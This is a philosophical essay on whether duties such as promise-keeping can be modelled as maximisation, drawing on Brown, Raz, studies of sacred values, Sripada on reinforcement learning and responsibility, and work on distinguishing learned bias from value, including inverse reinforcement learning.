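A philosopher who wants to explain the duty to keep a promise by maximising can count keeping or breaking the promise as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialising a moral theory as combining consequentialism with a ranking of outcomes that yields the same or nearly the same verdicts as the theory in every possible world. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to take whatever the theory treats as morally relevant about an act and count it among the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, breaking one counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, any outcome with a broken promise ranks below every outcome without one.

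But this recipe needs a more specific ranking than it first seems to. Suppose the reporter has promised silence to three sources. She can predict that if she turns down the bonus, she will be so short of money next month that she will sell the other two names. If she names this man now, she will keep her other promises. Many people would say that she should still keep silent, because she owes him silence today and may not sacrifice him to avoid breaking two other promises later.

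| What the ranking counts | Name him now | Stay silent, break two promises later | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every broken promise as −1, whoever breaks it | −1 | −2 | Name him |
| Only her own broken promises, each as −1 | −1 | −2 | Name him |
| Her breaking a promise now as −10, any other breach as −1 | −10 | −2 | Stay silent |

The ranking has to be relative to the agent, so that only her own breaches count. Otherwise she would have to break her word whenever doing so stopped two strangers from breaking theirs. That isn't enough here, because all three breaches would be hers, so the ranking also has to be relative to time, with what she does now counting for more than what she will do later. Even with a penalty of 10, she should break one promise to prevent eleven later breaches. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the version for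 an absolute duty, such as a duty not to lie, in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies.

A ranking relative to time changes from day to day. On Monday, the reporter would rather break one promise on Wednesday than two on Thursday, because the totals are −1 and −2. On Wednesday, breaking the one promise is a present breach and counts as −10, so she would rather break two on Thursday. She therefore maximises something different on each day, while the rule against breaking a promise in the present stays the same all week.

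A reinforcement learner can avoid this by discounting later penalties, but it may then break more promises than it has to. Suppose each broken promise carries a penalty of 1, multiplied by 0.4 for each day's delay. The penalty is 1 for one breach today and 0.8 for two tomorrow, so the learner keeps today's promise. Now suppose that on Monday the reporter has to accept one of two assignments. The first clashes with a promise she has made for Wednesday, and the second with two promises for Thursday. She should take the first, because she would then break only one promise. The discounted penalties are 0.16 for Wednesday and 0.128 for Thursday, so the learner would take the second.

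The designer could restore a single ranking by describing the outcomes in enough detail to distinguish a breach chosen on the day from one that an earlier choice made unavoidable. But the designer would have to consult the duty to know that this distinction matters.

### Brown's limits

Dreier and others have suggested that one can consequentialise every plausible moral theory. If so, consequentialism would exclude almost nothing. Brown argues that it does exclude some theories. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that an act is right if and only if no available alternative ranks higher. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

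- Agent neutrality: which of a given set of outcomes it is right to bring about doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one available option is always right.
- Dominance: if A is right and B is wrong in some situation, then B is wrong in every situation where A is available.

Many theories of rights are not agent-neutral. They forbid me to kill one innocent person even if that would stop someone else from killing two. If only you violate a right in one outcome and only I violate one in another, such a theory requires me to choose the first and you to choose the second, so no single ranking of the outcomes can be correct for both of us.

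The usual repair is to say that outcomes are good relative to a person. Brown replies that too many rankings then fit the theory. Nobody has to choose between an outcome that is good relative to her and an outcome that is good relative to someone else, so we can change how such pairs compare without changing any verdict about what to do. If many rankings fit equally well, there is no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. This is a serious objection to treating rights as part of consequentialism, but a weaker one to the idea that the reporter maximises something, because Brown allows that an agent-relative theory may give each person a different thing to maximise.

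Moral dilemmas are harder for any maximiser to accommodate. Suppose the reporter promised her editor to identify any source on request, and later promised a source never to name him. The editor now asks who he is. If breaking a promise is always wrong, she acts wrongly whatever she does. But with finitely many options, a complete ranking always puts at least one at the top, and consequentialism permits that option. The same holds if the ranking is incomplete. Brown argues that an option is one of the best if nothing is better than it, and that consequentialism can't forbid one of the best options.

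Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and thinks consequentialism is right to rule them out. Even if he is correct, the reporter could do the best thing available and still owe her editor an apology. Na'aman's idea of a warranted failure fits this case, but a ranking in which silence comes first doesn't include what she owes the editor she has let down.

Brown's main example of a violation of dominance is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so it is right to produce 100 but wrong to produce 80. Replacing the 120-unit option with a 60-unit one lowers the threshold to 80, so it becomes right to produce either 100 or 80. No fixed ranking allows this, because 80 would have to be worse than 100 in one situation and just as good in the other.

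Ordinary manners can have the same structure. If one of Sen's boys follows the rule of never taking the largest apple, he has to leave a medium apple when the only other one is small, but he may take it when there is also a large one. One could make the value of an outcome depend on what else is available, but Brown objects to this as he does to goodness relative to a person.

Paul Hurley thinks the limits are wider. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), he holds that the method succeeds only if it produces a substantive form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts as the original theory, and that it fails for Kant's ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. For Kant, for example, whether a false promise is wrong depends on whether the person could will her principle as a universal law. We could rank outcomes by whether somebody has acted on a principle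 that fails this test, but the ranking would then depend almost entirely on Kant's theory.

### Whether matching verdicts is enough

Suppose a ranking of outcomes does match every verdict about promises. We could then say that the reporter should keep silent because the outcome in which she names the man ranks lower. But it ranks lower because she promised. We got the ranking from the duty, so the ranking can't explain the duty. By contrast, a utilitarian who believes that only happiness is good can rank outcomes without first knowing which acts are right, so her ranking could explain why those acts are right.

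Brown defines consequentialism as only the claim that the right acts and the acts with the best outcomes are always the same, and he replies on behalf of consequentialisers that their claim was never about explanation. "The good" then names whatever people ought to maximise, just as eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" to name whatever burning things give off. The definition isn't empty, because there might be nothing that people ought to maximise, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. Brown chose this definition to make consequentialising as easy as possible, so that his limits would apply even to its most modest form.

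This modest claim is enough for someone who wants to predict the reporter's behaviour, or program a machine to imitate it, because those tasks require only the verdicts. It also removes what Dreier considers a stigma, since people who reject consequentialism seem to be saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could. Brown thinks they can avoid the stigma more simply by denying that there is any one thing everyone ought to maximise.

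A more ambitious reply is to derive the ranking from reasons. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, defends ranking outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer and directing her to bring about the highest-ranked one. The idea is attractive and explains something about the ranking, because what she ought to prefer may depend on facts about the man and what exposure would do to him. But her promise is surely one of the reasons she ought to prefer silence. The promise then explains the preference, which in turn explains the act, yet the promise could have given her a reason to act without the preference.

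The source can also release her from the promise. The outcome "she names a man who has released her" must then rank higher than "she names a man who has not". Anyone who understands promises knows how to revise the ranking, but someone who had only the original ranking, which included no such outcomes, would not. A person with the commitment can work out what it requires in cases the ranking doesn't cover.

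### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that promises affect deliberation differently from other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. An exclusionary reason removes those other reasons from the decision, however strong they are, rather than outweighing them.

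Raz's example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education only by considering what is good for the boy. An expensive school would be slightly better for the son, but paying for it would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. Suppose the benefit to the son has a weight of 2 and the book has a weight of 10. Without the promise, the book wins. If the promise were an ordinary reason with a weight of 9 in favour of the school, the school would win by 11 to 10, but the book would win if its weight rose to 12. If Raz is right, Colin shouldn't count the book at all, so the school wins even if the book has a weight of 1,000.

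The promise doesn't favour the school itself. If Colin learns that his son would be slightly happier elsewhere, he should choose the other school, although a reason of weight 9 for the expensive one would still prevail. He can also think about the book and long to write it, as long as he doesn't decide on that basis.

The reporter's promise may exclude the bonus and her dislike of the source in the same way, but probably not the fact that her silence would get somebody killed. Critics can fairly ask how anyone knows which reasons a promise excludes. They may suspect that we call a reason excluded whenever we are sure the promise should prevail over it. Raz can answer that which reasons a promise excludes depends on its purpose. A promise of confidentiality would be pointless if the person who made it could weigh it against offers to break it.

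A utility function can represent Colin's choices if it ranks outcomes differently depending on whether he has promised, so Raz's theory doesn't rule out describing him as a maximiser. But the theory does explain why the book counts for so much before the promise and for nothing after it, which a ranking alone does not.

### Values people refuse to trade

If people exclude some considerations from a decision, offering more of them shouldn't make a compromise more acceptable. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested something close to this in the West Bank and Gaza in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

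All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they also rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their people. For example, 46% of the settlers thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% took this attitude towards both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return.

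Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal in one of three randomly assigned versions. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were as follows.

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material incentive | The same, and the United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
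| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

Adding the incentive made non-absolutist settlers and students less outraged by the deal and less inclined to support violent opposition to it. It made absolutists, including absolutist refugees, more outraged and more inclined to support violence. For some participants, the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money.

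The symbolic concession reduced opposition among absolutists. Among settlers, it multiplied the odds of intense support for violence by 0.25, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 20%. Among students, it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by about 0.52. The concession didn't seem to make people more confident that both sides would carry out the deal peacefully, so opposition probably didn't fall just because they thought the deal was more likely to work.

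Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that such values are only "pseudosacred", because people who say they will never compromise often do when offered enough. Those studies mostly gave American students unrealistic choices. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast them with the random surveys of people involved in the conflict. But Ginges and colleagues also asked about hypothetical deals, and their participants lost nothing by refusing. Some may have exaggerated their anger to strengthen their side's bargaining position, although this doesn't easily explain why offers of money increased the anger and an apology reduced it.

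A defender of utility theory could reply that the money changed what the participants were choosing. Accepting a deal for peace is different from selling your homeland, so a person can consistently prefer the deal without the money. This reply is reasonable and fits all the data, but it has the same weakness as consequentialising, because we can assign the right utilities only after we know that the participants think some things are not for sale.

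The results don't quite fit Raz either. An excluded consideration should make no difference, but offering money made things worse. People may also have a rule against making such offers. The participants didn't treat their values as infinitely important, since they were less hostile to a sacrifice when the other side gave up something sacred too.

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, looked for a difference in the brain. They recruited 43 adults and scanned 32 of them. Participants read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You believe in God", and then chose one statement from each of 62 pairs of opposites. After the scan, they learned that for each choice they could either name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement or refuse to sell. They would have to sign a document containing their final answers. The researchers treated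 the answers that a participant refused to sell as sacred.

On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale. When the scanned participants answered a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months later, 96% of their sacred choices were unchanged. They said they had made 73% of their sacred choices by considering right and wrong, compared with 28% of the choices they had offered to sell.

When participants first read the statements, before they knew about the auction, the sacred ones produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Other studies had linked these regions to judgments of right and wrong and to the retrieval of rules. Statements that participants later offered to sell produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex, which earlier research had linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues concluded that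 people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than calculating their utility.

The auction is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants received the average payment across all their answers, with unsold answers counted as $0, so selling one more for $100 would have added only about $1.60 to their pay. They may have refused to sell because the money was trivial. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the payment for each answer was low, but point out that asking prices became rarer as they approached $100. This suggests that a somewhat higher limit would have changed little, but it doesn't show what people would have done for a million dollars.

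The scans also don't prove that people are following a rule when they think about right and wrong, because the same brain regions may be active for other reasons. Berns and colleagues did rule out some alternative explanations, such as the length of the statements and whether they concerned the law. They found no significant difference in the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two areas closely associated with reward, but that doesn't show that these areas had no role.

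A later study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, found a similar pattern among supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, who rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. When the value was sacred, they answered faster, and areas of the prefrontal and parietal cortex associated with deliberation were less active. This could mean that they were applying a rule, but people also decide quickly when one option is far better than another. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, cautions that participants in such studies were chosen for their extreme views, which limits how far the findings apply to other people.

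Even perfect evidence of rule-following in the brain would not refute the representational claim that people choose as if they maximised utility. Berns and colleagues mention that some economists model sacred values as preferences in which one thing takes absolute priority over another. The experiments count more directly against the neuroeconomists' hypothesis that the brain decides by putting every option on a common scale.

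### An agent that cannot act against its reward

Chandra Sripada thinks human beings may well work by such a scale. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he drew on this idea to argue that no agent built for reinforcement learning can be truly responsible for what it does.

Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. Sripada then imagines an agent whose reward function favours bad acts, and which therefore can't knowingly and competently do good instead.

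An agent that maximises reward also cannot learn to have better aims. A machine learning system improves by some measure of success that must be set before learning starts, and in reinforcement learning that measure is reward. The agent can discover that an act earns less reward than it expected, but it cannot learn from reward that the reward function is wrong. Sripada calls the reward function the agent's "North Star" and concludes that it would be unfair to blame an agent for following a bad one. Whether this conclusion applies to people depends on whether we are agents of this kind, which he considers an open empirical question.

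Sripada anticipates several attempts to solve the agent's problem. Giving it a more complex world doesn't change its reward function. Making it sometimes act at random only makes it less predictable. It could have a higher-order reward function for choosing among lower ones, but that function would also be fixed.

Sripada rejects an analogy between reward functions and the starting probabilities in Bayesian learning. People who start with different probabilities will converge on the truth if they get enough evidence and don't start out completely certain, so agents with different reward functions might similarly converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that a forecaster revises her probabilities to make them more accurate, but she doesn't revise the standard of accuracy. Her probabilities correspond to the agent's policy, and the standard corresponds to its reward function.

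These replies are convincing if the reward function fixes what the agent aims at. Turner's argument gives us a reason to doubt this, since a reward can strengthen a way of acting without becoming its goal. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but it skilfully ran to the end of the level. Sripada could say that it hadn't finished learning, and that it would have gone for the coin after enough training on levels where the coin was elsewhere. That is probably true, but no real agent learns everything, and we have to decide whether to blame real agents.

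Sripada's use of "competently" obscures part of the problem. If acting competently means getting the most reward available, then trivially a competent agent never chooses grapes. In the ordinary sense, an agent acts competently if it is good at achieving its own aims. An agent that has come to aim at grapes could pursue them competently while knowing exactly how much reward it is giving up.

De Font-Reaulx's theory, presented at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, leads to a similar objection. It holds that reward is only evidence of what an agent aims at, so an agent can decide that a reward signal is misleading and act against it. Sripada could reply that if something other than reward fixes what has basic value for the agent, and the agent can't change that either, it is no more responsible for its ultimate aims than if reward fixed them.

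Sripada allows that people acquire some of their aims. A boy who enjoys spending time with his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, the football team they watch together, and the team's success then becomes rewarding in itself. Sripada thinks an innate basis directs these attachments, so the agent is still not free of it. Still, the reporter could become attached to keeping her word in the same way, and the attachment might long outlast the approval that first encouraged it.

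It is also unclear why an agent should escape responsibility because it couldn't competently have acted otherwise. If the reporter is so honest that she could not knowingly betray a source, most people would think better of her for it. Sripada would have to either say that she deserves no credit or explain why a fixed reward function excuses bad acts without also making good ones less admirable. He says his argument doesn't require people to be responsible for their preferences to be responsible for their acts. But a bad reward function seems to excuse an agent mainly because the agent didn't choose it.

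Even if reward fixes an agent's aims, the agent might still be able to bind itself by a promise. Sripada considers an agent rewarded only for doing whatever morality requires. It starts with the principle of deceiving others when this is to its advantage, asks whether it could will that principle as a universal law, and gives it up. Such an agent could also work out that a release cancels a promise but a bonus doesn't. Sripada points out that an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same reasoning and remain unmoved.

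The moral agent can therefore revise any particular principle, but it can't ask whether to care about morality at all. The reporter can't disown all her values at once either, as Watson's account implies, but she can question any one of them by relying on another. An agent with a single fixed reward has no other standard by which to question it.

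## Learned bias and how it can be told from value

When the reporter questions one of her values by relying on another, she may conclude that the first was only ever a bias. Suppose she has always thought of herself as loyal to her sources, and then notices that every source she has protected talks as she does. She has to work out whether she has been keeping her promises, which she has reason to go on doing, or favouring people like herself, which she has reason to correct.

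### Senses of "bias"

"Bias" often means a social prejudice, such as an employer's preference for applicants of his own race. It can also mean a systematic error of judgment, like that of a builder who underestimates how long every job will take. A builder who guessed too high as often as too low would be inaccurate but not biased. People also call some habits biases, such as a driver's habit of always taking the motorway, even when the back road is quicker.

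In machine learning, an inductive bias is an assumption that a learning method needs in order to generalise from what it has observed. Suppose a program has seen that an input of 1 gives 2, an input of 2 gives 4 and an input of 3 gives 6. It seems obvious that 4 will give 8. But the rule

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits all three observations whatever number c is, and it predicts 8 + 6c for an input of 4. If c is 0 the answer is 8, and if c is 1 the answer is 14. The program can choose between them only if it already favours some rules over others, for example simple ones. A learner with no bias of this sort could never predict anything, so nobody would want to remove it altogether.

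Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, point out that calling something biased usually compares it with a standard the speaker leaves unstated. In the builder's case the standard is how long the job really takes, which anyone can check, but in the employer's case it is a principle of equal treatment, which somebody has to defend. People who disagree about the standard will also disagree about what is biased, and Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the remark that "one person's bias is another person's values". That is true of how people talk, but the employer's preference may still be worse than a preference for honest applicants.

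The reporter suspects that she has a learned bias, one that doesn't depend on reasons she would accept for it. It overlaps with prejudice, error and habit but isn't the same as any of them.

Being learned can't distinguish such a bias from a value, because people learn their values too. The reporter's parents may have taught her to keep her word through praise and scolding, and she may have picked up a distrust of certain accents from them in much the same way. Asking whether she would think differently if she had grown up elsewhere doesn't help either. If she had grown up in Missouri in the 1830s, she would probably have accepted slavery, but that gives her no reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. The history of a tendency can make us suspicious of it, but we need some other sign to confirm the suspicion.

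### Endorsement

One proposal is that a person's values are the tendencies she endorses and her biases are the ones she would disown. Implicit prejudice seems to fit this proposal well. Bioethics Today's *Welcoming the Concept of Alief to Medical Ethics* describes a woman who sincerely believes that all races are equally intelligent, but who gives an exam a different grade if she thinks a black student wrote it. If she found out, she would be ashamed and, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, would want the tendency not to move her.

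The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for the state that such a person is in. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes an alief as a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses to act, set off by something in a person's mind or surroundings, whether or not she notices. It produces behaviour directly, whereas a belief produces behaviour only together with a desire. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives the example of a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. She knows how strong the glass is and says sincerely that she is in no danger, yet she trembles, sweats and hurries across. Gendler would say that she believes the bridge is safe but has an alief that it isn't.

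Philosophers disagree about whether we need this extra state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. The visitor might simply have a strong desire not to look down a long drop. The grader's case is harder to explain by desire, because marking unfairly would serve no obvious desire of hers. She might instead have a belief about race that she doesn't know she has. According to Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, critics of this view say that implicit biases are unstable, insensitive to evidence and too inconsistent in guiding action to be beliefs, while supporters say that they are stable enough, respond to some evidence and do guide action, if haphazardly. If the supporters are right, the grader has two conflicting beliefs about race but avows only one, and it is less clear that the avowed belief represents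 what she thinks.

Psychologists usually look for implicit prejudice with timed tests. In the Implicit Association Test, a participant sorts faces and words using two keys, and the researchers measure whether she is quicker when, say, white faces share a key with pleasant words. These scores are a poor guide to what any one person will do. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 217 research reports, with about 36,000 participants, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found that the test made only a small contribution to predicting behaviour towards other groups, with a standardised coefficient of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship. Openly stated attitudes did no better, at 0.11, and the results varied greatly between studies. So a high score is weak evidence that the grader marks unfairly. Giving her the same scripts under different names would be much more informative.

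Suppose she does mark unfairly. Testing for endorsement gives the right result for her but the wrong one for a colleague who marks the same way and is proud of it. He thinks black students are less able, and he offers reasons. If endorsement turned a bias into a value, the grader could stop being prejudiced just by coming to approve of her bias. People can have terrible values, and the colleague may really value keeping those students down. But his marking would then express both a value and a prejudice, and the test wouldn't separate the two.

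### Stability under redescription

A bias often depends on how a thing is described, whereas a value, one might think, does not. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) summarises the best-known evidence, a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes for fighting it. Tversky and Kahneman described the programmes to one group by the number of people saved and to another by the number who would die.

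| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, and each saves 200 people on average. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other, because 72% and 78% add up to 150%, which is 50 points more than 100%.

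The way a choice is worded can affect experts too. Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which both physicians' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer changed markedly depending on whether they heard survival rates or death rates. Credit card firms made use of this effect when they lobbied for shops to describe the price difference between cash and cards as a "discount" for cash rather than a "surcharge" for cards.

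Most participants in the disease study presumably value human life. The wording changed their attitude to risk without changing that value. If a participant saw both versions, agreed that they described the same programmes, and still felt drawn to opposite answers, she could hardly regard both inclinations as expressing her values, and she might not be able to tell which one did.

But redescribing an option often adds something relevant. The reporter may be happy to "publish a fact about a public figure" and refuse to "sell the name of a man who trusted her", even if a single act would fit both descriptions. Her answers differ because the first description omits her promise, not because of framing. To use the test, we have to know which differences between two descriptions matter, and that is partly a question about values. Stability across descriptions also proves little, since the proud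 grader would mark down the same students however anyone described them.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for a single bias, status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of the studies they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep their service and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

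The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse. We ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is best, or at least better than any amount near it. Few amounts can meet that condition, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. If she can't explain it, we have some reason to suspect status quo bias.

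Bostrom and Ord apply this to people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence by a medically safe method. Almost all of these people would also oppose lowering it. They could meet the challenge by giving a good explanation of why both changes would be bad. Someone who wants human hearts to stay the same size relative to the body can point out that evolution would have weeded out worse proportions. Someone who opposes a switch to metric units in the United States can point to the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord think neither explanation works for intelligence, because modern life makes demands on the mind that our ancestors never faced, and the difficulties of adjusting would be temporary while the benefits would last.

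They add a story to deal with the costs of change. A poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer. Someone who objected to enhancement only because change is disruptive would now have to favour putting more poison in the water. Nearly everybody finds that absurd, which suggests that the original objection wasn't about disruption.

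*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the reversal test has a narrower range than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way for opponents of enhancement to answer it. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) goes further and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Nebel holds that failing the test is evidence of an irrational bias but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

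Friendship shows how a preference for the status quo could be rational. Suppose a woman would refuse to swap her oldest friend for someone slightly duller or slightly wittier. She values him, and a replacement would be someone else, so she need not believe that he has the ideal amount of wit. On Nebel's view, she can have a reason to keep a valuable thing that she wouldn't have if it didn't already exist, and this reason can be deeper than the bare fact that it is the status quo. Bostrom and Ord can accept this explanation, but then we can't use their reversal test to determine whether attachment to existing things is itself a bias, because we have to decide that before we know whether she has passed.

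The reporter either keeps her promise or breaks it, so she has no quantity to vary. She can still imagine that a man with a different accent had given her the same documents in return for the same promise. If she would name him for the bonus, the promise isn't what keeps her quiet now. But this test can mislead too. She might go to prison to protect her brother but not a stranger, and most people would call that love. They think kinship, unlike an accent, can justify unequal treatment.

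### Huckleberry Finn

A value may differ from a learned bias in that only the value responds to reasons. Philosophers have tested this idea on Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

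Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's failure to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Bennett observes that Huck can give reasons against helping Jim but none in favour of it. Jim's words make Huck unable to turn him in, but Huck still believes he ought to.

Huck's sympathy for Jim is a much better guide to what he should do than his belief that he should return Jim to his owner. Yet the sympathy looks like the bias by the criteria considered so far. He acquired it on the journey, he disowns it, and it doesn't depend on any reason he would accept, whereas he endorses the belief as a principle and can defend it. So either a learned bias can be better than a value, or we have to stop defining bias by the reasons a person would accept.

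Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions of Jews and described it as a heavy duty that he and his men had to carry out despite their human feelings. Himmler held himself to a standard that outlasted his inclinations, as the reporter does. Normative commitment distinguishes a principle from a passing desire, but the principle can itself be a prejudice.

Nomy Arpaly, who defended the reward theory of desire with Schroeder, thinks that Huck responds to reasons without knowing it. On her reading, as Clarke (2020) describes it in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Huck constantly notices things during the journey that show Jim to be a person like himself, and he comes to see Jim as a person without ever concluding that he is one. When Huck fails to hand Jim over, he is acting on Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason, and he deserves praise for it. James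 Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this objection.

If Arpaly is right, we should ask what a tendency responds to, not how the person would defend it. The grader's marks vary with the name on the script, which has no bearing on the quality of the answers. Huck's reluctance depends on what he has seen of a man who trusts him, which matters a great deal to whether he should send the man back into slavery. On this test, the grader's tendency counts as bias and Huck's as value, which is the correct result. The proud grader's tendency also counts as bias, because his reasons are bad.

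Clarke doubts that Huck's sympathy was so discerning. When Jim says he will free his children from slavery, by stealing them if necessary, Huck feels for their owner, a man he has never met, and expresses no sympathy for the children. Near the end of the book, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from the cabin where he is held prisoner, but they drag out the rescue for three weeks to make it resemble Tom's favourite adventure stories. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck raises only practical objections. Clarke concludes that Huck never really perceives Jim as a person, and that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions.

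These episodes are good evidence that Huck's sympathy was unreliable, but it may still have responded to a reason on the raft. People can be sensitive to a reason in one situation and miss it in the next, especially when an admired friend is making a game of it. Arpaly's proposal could also be right about bias even if Twain's Huck is a poor example.

Responsiveness to reasons is the most promising of these marks, but we can use it only if we know what the reasons are. Someone who shared Huck's principles would say that Huck's conscience was responding to a real reason, Miss Watson's property rights, and that his sympathy was interfering.

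### The same behaviour from opposite aims

An observer might hope to avoid such judgments by collecting more evidence about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and tries to infer the reward function that she is pursuing. People make systematic mistakes, so the program also has to infer how she gets from her reward function to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever does this. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π:

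p(R) = π.

The reward function is supposed to contain what the person wants, and the planner contains all her rationality, habits and biases. The program is given only her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it is given this policy in full and without error, so it can already predict what she would do in every situation, and observing her further would add no information.

Suppose it knows what the reporter would do in three situations. One explanation is that she has the reward function R and a rational planner, which always picks the option with the higher reward. The other is that all her rewards have the opposite sign and she has an anti-rational planner, which always picks the option with the lower reward.

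| Situation | R: silent / name him | Rational planner | −R: silent / name him | Anti-rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is offered a bonus | 5 / 1 | Silent | −5 / −1 | Silent |
| She is offered a much larger bonus | 5 / 4 | Silent | −5 / −4 | Silent |
| The source has released her | 1 / 3 | Name him | −1 / −3 | Name him |

According to the first explanation she wants to keep her word and succeeds. According to the second she wants to betray the man and gets it wrong every time. The two will agree in any further situation too, because the highest number in a list becomes the lowest when every sign changes. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then

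(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Other explanations fit her behaviour equally well. The reporter might have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward, in which case she could want anything, or want nothing and act only from habit. For any reward function, some planner maps it to her policy.

The difficulty also affects her original question. Suppose she would keep promises to sources who share her accent and break them to everyone else. She may value all promises equally but have a planner that goes wrong when she hears an unfamiliar accent, or she may value protecting people like herself and have a planner that works perfectly. Both explanations predict the same acts, but the first attributes them to a bias and the second to a value.

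### Why simplicity does not help

Many explanations often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. That was how the program with three observations could choose 8 instead of 14. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that the simplest explanations of human behaviour include absurd ones.

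A short instruction that flips the signs of both the planner and the reward function is enough to turn the sensible explanation of the reporter into its anti-rational counterpart. The two programs are therefore nearly equal in length, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to prefer one.

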